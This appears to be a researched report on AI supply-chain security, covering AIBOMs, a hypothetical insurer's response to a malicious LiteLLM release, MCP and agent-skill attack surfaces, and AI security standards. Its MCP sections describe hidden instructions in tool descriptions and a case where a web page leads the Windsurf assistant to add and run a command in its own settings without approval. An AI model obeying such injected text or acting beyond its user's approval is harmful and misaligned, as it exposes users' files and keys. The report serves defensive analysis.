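On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what an AIBOM should contain. They list 50 elements in seven groups:

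| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, uptime |

The model description also covers lineage, the earlier models from which the developer made this one. That would help a company trace a compromised base model. Other elements, such as a system's uptime, have little to do with exposure.

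Under the guidelines, the elements are "not mandatory". *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, argues that this makes them hard to use as a minimum. It also calls elements such as "security controls" open-ended, and objects that the agencies wrote the guidelines without input from a wide range of organisations.

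The complaint about vagueness is more serious. Like the G7 guidelines, CISA's guidance for ordinary software doesn't create requirements, but a buyer can copy its 17 fields into a contract and check whether the supplier has filled them in. By contrast, two suppliers could describe their security controls in completely different ways and both claim to follow the G7 guidelines.

### One company and one malicious release

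Suppose an insurance company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. The insurer took an open-weight model, trained an adapter for it on past customer chats, and connected the result to an agent framework that looks up policies. A simplified version of its list might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, name, exact revision on the hub, hash | The adapter adjusts it |
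| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 customer chats, June 2026 version, contains personal data | The insurer trained the adapter on it |
| Adapter | Version 3, made by the insurer, hash | Part of the assistant |
| Training code | The insurer's own script, with PyTorch 2.10.0 | Produced the adapter |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.14.1 and its dependencies | Runs the model |
| Agent framework | Version 2.3 | Includes LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
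| Outside service | Web address of a commercial model | Answers the hardest questions |

On 21 October 2026, the insurer's security team learns that LiteLLM 1.107.0 is malicious. Package-URL, a common naming scheme, identifies this release as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0`. The team runs a query across the lists for all the company's systems:

```
FIND    every system whose list contained pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0
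DURING  any period since 21 October 2026, 11:40 UTC
SHOW    the system's owner and the chain of components that leads to the match
```

The query returns the customer assistant and shows that LiteLLM came in through the agent framework. Nobody at the insurer chose LiteLLM, so a search of the packages its engineers requested would have missed it. The team can now take the assistant offline and start replacing its keys. The list doesn't show whether the malware ran or what it stole.

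The query covers a period because an engineer might have installed a newer release that afternoon. The assistant's current list would then no longer show the compromised release, even though the attackers still had the assistant's keys. CISA recommends a new list for every release, and the insurer needs to keep the old ones.

The hash matters if the insurer runs LiteLLM as a container image. An entry with only the image's label, such as "main-stable", wouldn't show whether the insurer had downloaded the malicious image or the earlier, safe one with the same label.

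Most of the insurer's systems won't match the query, and the team will want to be sure that those systems are safe. CISA says an SBOM should be thorough enough for its reader to conclude that a system is safe if the component isn't listed. CycloneDX lets the list's author mark each part of the list as complete, incomplete or unknown. The query can then return "don't know" for an incomplete list instead of a false "no".

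Nobody seems to have measured how much time such lists save in an AI incident. For software in general, CISA says organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to newly discovered vulnerabilities, but it gives no figures.

### What the query misses

A component list can miss copied code. SGLang's developers adapted a flawed file from vLLM, but a list that names SGLang won't match a warning about vLLM. CISA recommends recording borrowed code as if it were a separate copy of the original project, and linking the two. This works only if developers remember what they borrowed. Code bundled inside a package causes a similar problem, since a tool that reads only package names will find OpenCV but not the copy of FFmpeg inside it.

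The insurer also knows little about how others trained its base model. If the maintainers of a public dataset announced that attackers had poisoned it, the insurer would want to know which of its models had been trained on it. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data as a trade secret, so this information is missing for the models people use most. They want suppliers to record such gaps explicitly. CISA also asks whoever writes the component list to say whether they don't know something or are withholding it. These records wouldn't tell the insurer which models were affected, but they would show which suppliers to ask.

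Services that the insurer reaches over the network are even harder to check. The insurer's list gives the address of the commercial model, but a query of that list won't find LiteLLM if the model's provider runs it. The provider could share its own list, but CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that a new list for each change could overwhelm both sides. It suggests that customers could request snapshots automatically.

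An SBOM normally covers what a program needs in order to run, not the tools that built it. In March 2026, LiteLLM was exposed through Trivy, a scanner in its release pipeline that wouldn't have appeared in a list of LiteLLM's own dependencies. CycloneDX has a section for recording build steps, but someone has to fill it in. Engineers' laptops also need a separate search, as Comet found when it checked its engineers' machines.

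*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) identifies a related weakness in the usual formats, which connect a vulnerability to a package but not to the models trained with that package. If the insurer's copy of PyTorch had been malicious in June, for example, the query should also return every adapter the insurer trained with it. The paper's own format, also called TAIBOM, records this link.

Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the older formats. It describes SPDX as treating datasets as plain files, although SPDX 3.0 has a profile for them. It also compares features on paper instead of testing each format on a real incident. But the missing link is important, because updating a library doesn't repair a model already trained with it.

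### How complete the lists are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest study so far. It used OWASP's free generator to make an AIBOM for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The generator collects whatever it can find on a model's page.

| Information | Share of lists |
|---|---|
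| Model's name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

These lists would therefore identify a model reliably but often omit the data behind it. Publishers who cite a research paper name a dataset for 65% of their models, compared with 35% of other models. The study doesn't seem to report how often the lists include a model's base model. The insurer would need that information if attackers had tampered with a base model.

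The generator also scores each list for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100. This score isn't very informative. Up to 20 points are for four fields that describe the list itself, such as its format and serial number, and every list got full marks for those. Almost every list also had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

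The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every list, though at least some publishers very likely wrote down what their models were for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected which fields appear, so the 39% figure for datasets could also be too low. On the other hand, they left out models with 100 downloads or fewer, whose pages may well be worse.

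Smaller studies also suggest that software can fill in only part of a component list. Rajbahadur and colleagues report a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company in which automatic collection could fill 40% of the fields for models from other suppliers. *AIGen* (2026) tested a tool that also uses a language model to write some entries. On eight projects, the tool was highly accurate on structured fields but less accurate on free text.

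A full list may still be wrong. Grác and Ukrop write in *Unpacking AI's black box* that most users cannot check whether an AIBOM matches the product they received. They suggest comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its supposed base model. Fine-tuning should change the early layers only slightly, so large differences there would be a warning sign. This comparison could expose a false claim about the base model, but not a backdoor added with small changes to the weights.

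No study appears to have compared a large number of AIBOMs with the systems they describe. For ordinary software, CISA says tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate lists, but it cites no measurements to support this.

### Why suppliers don't make them and buyers don't ask

A few companies have started working with these lists. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* explains that the company's product attaches a list to each model and can export it in either format. Red Hat is developing a program that guides teams through collecting the information. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally, perhaps partly in expectation of a government requirement. These examples don't show how many companies use such tools, but *AIBoMGen* describes adoption of the AI extensions as limited.

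The IST memo blames a gap between policy goals and file formats. Governments say they want transparency, and SPDX and CycloneDX can hold the information, but nobody has settled which fields every supplier must provide. Suppliers might therefore collect too little, or spend money on data nobody uses. Toolmakers don't know what to build, and customers don't know what to ask for, so suppliers have little reason to start collecting the data.

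Friedman and Leiserson propose introducing requirements in two stages. Government contracts would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their software, models, datasets and services, good enough to assess a new threat quickly. Meanwhile, a working group would agree on the minimum contents of a component list, which contracts would later require suppliers to hand over. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that in the first stage, buyers would have to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists.

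Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from experience rather than a survey of suppliers or buyers. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years and now advises companies on supply chain transparency, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether AIBOMs are worth having.

### Do the lists go out of date, burden small projects or help attackers?

A list describes a system at one moment, and AI systems change often. For packages and model files, the build software can produce a new list each time. That doesn't work for agents that choose their tools while running. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM can show what such a system is made of but not what it is doing at a particular time, so its owner also needs logs of the tools it used.

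Small projects may not have time for more paperwork. One engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the company usually gave documentation a low priority, then spent a lot of time explaining things that nobody had written down. Software can do some of this work. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, a tool that makes component lists for Python applications and reads information directly from model files, including safetensors. Pitloom can't recover facts about the training data that the developer never recorded.

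However, the developer doesn't have to make the list, because CISA's guidance allows someone other than a component's producer to write it. The companies that benefit could do the work, but hundreds of them would waste effort if they described the same model separately. Erfan and colleagues produced almost 98,000 lists with a free tool, and Hugging Face could likewise generate lists for everyone and let publishers correct them.

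The last objection is that attackers can use a list of exact versions to work out which flaws to try. CISA answers that suppliers can restrict who sees a list, as long as the people who need it can get it and load it into their security tools. Secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone can already read the dependencies of an open-source project, and the criminals who broke into Ray clusters found them without such lists.

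The risk is greater for a list that follows all the G7 guidelines, because it would also describe the system's data flows and security controls. A supplier could give customers only the names, versions and hashes they need to check whether they are exposed.

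## Are standard agent protocols repeating the pattern?

To look up customers' policies, the insurer's assistant needs a connection between its language model and the company's database. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. It has since become the de facto standard for AI agents. Developers download its official libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its latest specification.

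The application that a person uses, such as a chat program or coding assistant, is the host. It contains a client, which exchanges messages with one or more servers, and each server offers tools. Looking up a policy goes roughly like this:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language, such as "Finds a policy by customer name".
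3. The host gives the descriptions to the language model, which chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.
5. The host adds the result to the text the model is working from.

Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that the model reads tool descriptions as trusted text. Anyone who controls a server can therefore hide instructions to the model in a description, much as an attacker can in a chat template. They can also change the description after a user has approved the server.

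### Installing a server or a skill

Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine. To add one, the user puts a command in the host's settings file, or clicks a link that does so. The host then runs the command, which typically fetches a package from npm or PyPI and starts it. The server has the same permissions as the user, so it can read the user's files and any access keys stored in the environment. Installing a local server therefore carries the same risks as installing any other package, including the kind of takeover that hit LiteLLM.

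A remote server runs on someone else's machine and can't read the user's files directly. But it may have access to the user's online accounts, such as a cloud workspace or a payment service.

Agents can also gain abilities from skills, which are folders containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The agent first sees only a short description and loads the rest when a task seems to call for it. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found scripts in 44% of the skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw, but in only 12% to 16% of those from three other sources. Most of these skills therefore contain no scripts, but their instructions can still tell an agent to run commands. Unit 42 warns that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

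Anthropic wrote both standards. MCP has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation project that published *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), a guide to the July 2026 version of the protocol. A group of lead and core maintainers manages its specification. Anthropic published the skill format as an open specification, according to *SkillProbe* (2026), but each marketplace decides who can publish skills and what to check. In February 2026, ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish a skill.

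### Is running any command a design flaw?

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that MCP was unsafe by design, because its official libraries start a local server by running whatever command the settings contain. This becomes a problem in products that let outsiders influence the settings. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes an attack on the coding assistant Windsurf that begins when a developer visits a web page with hidden instructions. Windsurf follows the instructions, adds a command to its own MCP settings and runs it without asking the developer.

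Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all told OX that the behaviour was expected. They mainly argue that a universal standard has to be flexible, so it shouldn't restrict which programs developers can start. OX reports that Anthropic considers checking the input to be the developer's responsibility, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected".

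OX objects to relying on so many separate developers to check input correctly. Its researchers obtained more than ten CVE entries for products that failed to check it properly, including LiteLLM, LangFlow and Windsurf. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, called the findings evidence of "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure".

The maintainers are right that a local server can't start unless something runs a command. In the Windsurf case, the more direct mistake was letting a web page change the settings without the user's approval. But, as the critics say, when a shared library relies on the developers who use it to add a safeguard, some will leave it out, as the developers of three AI libraries did with Hydra.

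MCP's maintainers had already accepted some responsibility. Nine months earlier, Delimarsky (2025) proposed a rule, now final, in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. It requires any client with one-click installation to show the user the full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. The rule doesn't clearly cover an assistant that edits its own settings file, and Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands anyway.

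OX's estimate of how far the problem reaches is less convincing. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) repeats OX's figures of 150 million downloads and more than 200,000 public servers "potentially exposed". As with LiteLLM, downloads don't show how many people were at risk. The search company Censys found only about 21,000 MCP servers on the public internet in May 2026, though OX may also have counted other programs that use MCP.

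### The flaw in mcp-remote

A mistake in one popular program is easier to fix than a disputed design. Early MCP hosts could connect only to local servers, so many people used mcp-remote, a small local program that passes messages to a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that guides from Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face recommended the program, and Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports that it had more than 437,000 downloads.

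When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. Because mcp-remote didn't check the address properly, a malicious server could send one that made Windows run a command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the victim to connect to a malicious server or intercept an unencrypted connection to a legitimate one. JFrog rated the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 and demonstrated the attack, but reported no victims.

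The maintainer promptly fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16, a single release that could protect every user who installed it. By then, hosts such as Cursor and Windsurf had begun connecting to remote servers directly, so some users no longer needed mcp-remote. JFrog's example settings don't specify a version, so new users would normally get the latest fix, but also any malicious release.

### The campaign on ClawHub

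Attackers don't need a flaw in the protocol or its software if they can get people to install something malicious. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security discovered a campaign on ClawHub that it named ClawHavoc. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that the company's researchers examined 2,857 skills and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

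The skills had ordinary names, such as "youtube-summarize-pro". According to The Hacker News (2026), their instructions listed fake prerequisites that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi later raised its count of malicious skills to 824 as the marketplace grew. The number of victims could be much smaller or larger, because Koi counted skills rather than the people who installed them.

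Some registries are also vulnerable to the takeover of abandoned names, which Unit 42 demonstrated on Hugging Face. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven GitHub repositories whose names an attacker could claim. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads. ClawHub avoids this problem by storing the skills itself. Many MCP registries have a similar weakness because they list only a link to each server's files. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that an attacker could hijack 111 servers on the registry mcp.so through their maintainers' accounts, and 98 through redirected links.

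### How many MCP servers are insecure?

Two large studies tested remote servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched for likely addresses and sent each an MCP greeting to confirm that it was an MCP server. Padilla, an independent researcher, found fewer servers but also tried out their tools.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
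|---|---|---|
| Servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| No login or key of any kind | 40.6% | 22.8% of the 464 in the largest scan |
| No OAuth | 69.6% | 91.8% of the 414 tested |

OAuth is a standard way for users to log in and grant a program limited access to their accounts. Many of the 91.8% of servers without it require a key instead, though Padilla sometimes describes the whole group as unauthenticated. The 22.8% figure is a better measure of how many servers are open to anyone.

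An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. The researchers also checked 100 of their confirmed servers by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, along with 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's machine. Padilla identified these tools partly by their names and descriptions, so some may do less than their descriptions suggest. The servers Padilla had rated critical were more likely to stay online. Three days after the largest scan, 22% of these 41 servers had disappeared, compared with 41.6% of all 464 servers scanned.

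Neither study covers servers that run on users' own machines, which outsiders can't reach over the internet. Researchers have to study those servers through source code and published vulnerabilities, and a search for "MCP" in the CVE catalogue returns mostly irrelevant results. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed that 24 of 119 such entries concerned the protocol's software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) kept 35 of 116. Counting the raw search results would therefore exaggerate the number of known flaws by a factor of three to five.

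### How many skills are malicious?

Estimates for skills vary even more, mainly because researchers count different things. Snyk, which sells security tools, scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and found security flaws in 1,467. The title of its report, Snyk (2026), calls these "1467 Malicious Payloads", but the count includes flaws of any kind, such as careless handling of passwords. Snyk rated 534 skills as having a critical flaw, and its staff confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious.

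The report also warns that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk's scanners found no critical flaws in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh.

Snyk presents that result as a false-positive rate of 0%, but 100 skills are too few to establish this. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 harmless skills would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. A 3% rate would mean around 120 false alarms among 3,984 skills. The scanners might also produce more false alarms on less popular skills. At least one of Snyk's figures also appears to be wrong. The February report found passwords or keys written into 10.9% of ClawHub skills, but a later account, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7%.

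Other researchers have also examined ClawHub. *ClawdPwned* found that 49 of 2,556 skills were probably malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, studied the skills that were public on 31 May 2026. Two of the six researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and the other four work for NVIDIA, which made one of the scanners.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
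|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The last figure doesn't prove that ClawHub became safer. By May the marketplace was far larger, and the snapshot left out anything the staff had already removed. An AI model assigned the labels, and no person checked them. It called another 25,504 skills "suspicious", which often means only that a skill can do a lot of damage if something goes wrong.

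The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, and all three flagged only 468 of the 67,453 skills. Of the 206 skills that the model classified as malicious, the antivirus service VirusTotal had flagged 150, while NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for risky instructions, had flagged 14. This doesn't show that VirusTotal is more accurate, because the model's input included the scanners' results.

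Holzbauer and colleagues tried to find out how many alerts were false. They took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged the same skill, and used a language model to check whether the skill made sense as part of the software project it came from. For example, a skill that runs network scans would be normal in a project for security testing. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

That result is weak evidence about ClawHub, because the researchers had to exclude its skills, which had no surrounding project to compare them with. The language model also read only short extracts from each project, so an attacker could have hidden something elsewhere or written a convincing project around a malicious skill. But two people independently reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless, which suggests most of the alerts were false.

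As with pickle files, a count weighted by downloads would be more useful. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) comes closer to this by leaving out skills that nobody uses. It also leaves out the most popular skills, on the grounds that they already get plenty of scrutiny, although an attack on one of them would reach the most people.

### Did the protections come earlier than for model files?

MCP's designers added protections much sooner than the developers of model formats did. Researchers had been warning about pickle for at least 11 years when Hugging Face released safetensors. MCP's first version did not require a login for remote servers, but its maintainers added rules for OAuth in March 2025, less than five months later.

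| | Model files | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on running code | Safetensors, from 2022 | Approval for one-click installation, proposed in July 2025 | No sandbox by default on ClawHub in February 2026 |
| Signatures | A common specification, from 2025 | Recommended for local servers | Proposed but not in use on ClawHub in May 2026 |

The protections still came after the standard had begun to spread. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP's designers had one application and one local server in mind, and a program that only the user's own machine can reach has little need for a login. When developers began putting servers on the internet, many still didn't require one. Padilla blames the official tools, which create a remote server without a login unless the developer adds one. Ray's developers similarly designed their software for closed networks.

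Sandboxing is also harder for agents than for model files. Safetensors works because loading a model's weights doesn't require running code, whereas a local MCP server is a program that has to run. A sandbox could stop a weather tool from reading the user's documents, but a tool for editing documents needs access to them.

With a common specification, maintainers can change the rules faster than operators change the software they run. The maintainers can publish a new requirement within months, and all four main official libraries supported the July 2026 version on the day it came out. But the specification still allows servers without logins, and each operator has to decide whether to require a login. Padilla found that some developers fixed a reported flaw within 24 hours, while others didn't reply for weeks or had abandoned their projects.

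The need to keep existing software working also delays security fixes. Many MCP servers let any client register itself for OAuth automatically, so their operators don't have to approve each one by hand. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with this feature and found related security flaws in 96.6% of them. In the July 2026 version, the maintainers advise developers to switch to a newer method, but they have kept the old one working so that existing software doesn't break. They plan to remove it in a later version and have not set a date.

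## What do standards bodies require, and does compliance make AI systems safer?

Most formal standards for AI security apply to organisations. They cover how a company checks its suppliers, limits access to its systems and prepares for attacks, whereas MCP's specification covers how two programs should exchange messages. Few of these standards are legally binding, and hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

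### What the documents require of suppliers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to manage its AI work. One of its controls requires a process for ensuring that whatever the company buys from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. But the company defines that approach itself, and can leave out a control if it explains why. An auditor could therefore certify two companies that check their suppliers very differently.

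*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is more specific. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and one of its 13 principles covers the supply chain. Developers and operators "shall follow secure software supply chain processes", but the standard doesn't define that phrase. An operator may still use a poorly secured component, for example because no other supplier offers it, but must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with users.

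The standard also requires companies to assess the risks of any outside component and run their own evaluations of any released model they plan to use. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share, and record where they got public training data. ETSI recommends noting the web address and the date, so that a developer who hears about a poisoned website can check whether its pages are in the training data. Customers may not be able to check for themselves, because ETSI only recommends that developers share these records.

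The US government's standards agency, NIST, gives advice instead of setting requirements. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) adapts the agency's general guidelines on secure software to AI. NIST calls the document "not a checklist to follow" and expects each organisation to choose the tasks that suit it. It suggests giving high priority to checking the integrity, origin and security of models from elsewhere. It only suggests that organisations "consider" using a safe file format, under a low-priority task, despite pickle's security record.

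NIST also advises developers to reuse well-secured software where they can, because someone has already checked it and new code may contain new flaws, which is the main argument for shared components. LiteLLM instead wrote its own code for sending requests to Mistral, and so avoided the malicious release of Mistral's library. NIST's advice may still be right on average, but well-secured software can suddenly become insecure.

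A second NIST project will select controls for AI from SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security measures. The selections, called overlays, will cover five situations, including a company using a language model as an assistant and a company developing AI. The newest document listed on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page is an outline for one of the five, from January 2026. The project got its current name in October, after an executive order required US agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

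Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft known as prEN 18282, covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and tampered models. It describes how to prevent, detect and respond to each attack, repair the damage and limit the consequences. Providers can use different measures if they can justify them. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it would apply to a backdoored base model but probably not to a malicious Python package.

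The most practical advice comes from the cyber security agencies of eight countries. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which led the work, describes the March 2026 edition as a revised and expanded version of an earlier publication. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the same partners, including the US National Security Agency. In the copy from NCSC New Zealand, the agencies recommend using, wherever possible, file formats that can't run code, because these "rarely have significant downsides". They also suggest contract terms giving customers the right to audit suppliers, and advise customers to make sure suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them.

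A large customer can negotiate such terms with a commercial supplier. But many of the packages that AI systems depend on are free, and their licences typically disclaim all responsibility. A company that uses one usually has no contract with the maintainers, and so no right to audit their work.

### Which of them are binding?

In December 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products that contain software, was the only one of these instruments that legally required companies to meet a security duty.

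| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, and auditors can certify companies |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary, with a companion document on how to assess compliance |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary advice |
| NIST control overlays | Unfinished |
| prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Joint guidance from eight countries | Voluntary advice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with reporting duties in force and product rules due in December 2027 |

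A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. National standards bodies across Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. A government or large company could now require it in a contract, and ETSI recommends that companies check whether their own suppliers follow it.

The AI Act gives some voluntary standards legal weight. According to the Council of the European Union, companies can choose whether to use a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request to support a law. A company that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements, while a company that doesn't has to show compliance in another way. A published standard carries this presumption only after the Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's official journal, according to the Commission's *General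 FAQ*.

These standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the one on cybersecurity is due to be published on 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists the delayed standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

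The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that manufacturers must report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the initial assessment. The reports go to ENISA and to the national response teams of the countries where the product is on sale.

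Open-source stewards, organisations that support free software without selling it, have longer to prepare. Their reporting duties start on 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The PyTorch Foundation would probably count as a steward. The law's full security requirements for products also start that month, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

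In the United States, the main new commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed a White House accord in September 2026, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards are agreed. None of the six companies is a small supplier like LiteLLM, but a weakness in a small supplier's software can also affect large companies.

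### Would the clauses have stopped the LiteLLM attack?

The LiteLLM release of October 2026 is a good test of these documents because it came from a trusted project's own pipeline and had a valid signature. Suppose that both LiteLLM and the insurance company in the earlier example had followed all of the documents.

| What happened | Closest requirement or advice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM left an exposed master key working | ETSI: create and test an incident plan | Might have prevented the break-in |
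| AI agents had a token with the owner's full powers | ETSI: give an AI system only the permissions it needs | Would probably have prevented the release |
| The attackers' tasks ran 11 days before the release | NIST: monitor development systems continuously | Might have detected the attackers in time |
| The pipeline signed the malicious files | ETSI and NIST: publish hashes or signatures | None |
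| The insurer installed the new version | Joint guidance: scan and test software | Might have detected the malware |
| The insurer looked for affected systems | ETSI: keep an inventory that includes dependencies | Would have limited the damage |

The ETSI clause that best fits the LiteLLM case requires developers to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality". The owner's token gave LiteLLM's agents far more permissions than they needed.

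The clauses are broad, however, so it is easy to find one that fits after an attack. Almost any theft of a powerful password involves a breach of the rule about unnecessary permissions. A better test is whether an auditor visiting LiteLLM in September would have noticed the token. The token was in an experimental system outside the release pipeline, and a company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification decides which parts of its work the certificate covers. An auditor who looked only at the pipeline would have found approval rules and signed releases, all apparently in order.

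The insurer's checks on its supplier would probably not have helped either. LiteLLM had made improvements in response to the March attack, so a reviewer would have had good reason to trust it more in October than before.

Staying on a fixed version protected most users, but the documents are vague about this practice. ETSI requires companies to "manage version control" without saying whether a live system may install new releases automatically. The eight agencies are more specific about models, recommending a register of approved versions and tests of each new version before anyone uses it. For software packages, they recommend integrity checks, malware scans and prompt patches. If the insurer had kept a similar register for packages, its systems would not have installed version 1.107.0 until someone had examined it.

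ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a system to a known good state. Restoring it would remove the malware, but the attackers would still have the insurer's cloud keys, so the insurer would also need an incident plan that lists every key the assistant could access.

The Cyber Resilience Act would have applied only after the malware was public. LiteLLM sells a paid edition, so it probably counts as a manufacturer if it has customers in the EU. Its first report would have been due a day after its staff learned of the malicious release, long after PyPI had withdrawn the package. The report could still have helped national authorities warn companies to replace their keys, since some victims of the March attack had apparently not done so months later.

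### Is there evidence that compliance works?

No study seems to have compared attacks on AI developers that follow these standards with attacks on those that don't. It is too early to expect one for ETSI's standard, which national bodies had until September 2026 to adopt. ISO/IEC 42001 is older, but to study its effect researchers would need a list of certified companies, a record of their security incidents and a similar group of uncertified companies. The incident records are the hardest to get because companies often keep incidents secret.

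The closest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organisations of any kind if they have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and defences against malware. The UK government says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

That doesn't mean the certificate prevents 92% of claims, because careful organisations are more likely to apply for one. Suppose that 500 careful firms each have a 2% chance of making a claim in a year and 500 careless firms a 10% chance, and that the certificate changes nothing. If 80% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones get certified, the figures look like this:

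| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 | 100 |
| Careless firms | 50 | 450 |
| Expected claims | 13 | 47 |
| Claims per 100 firms | 2.9 | 8.5 |

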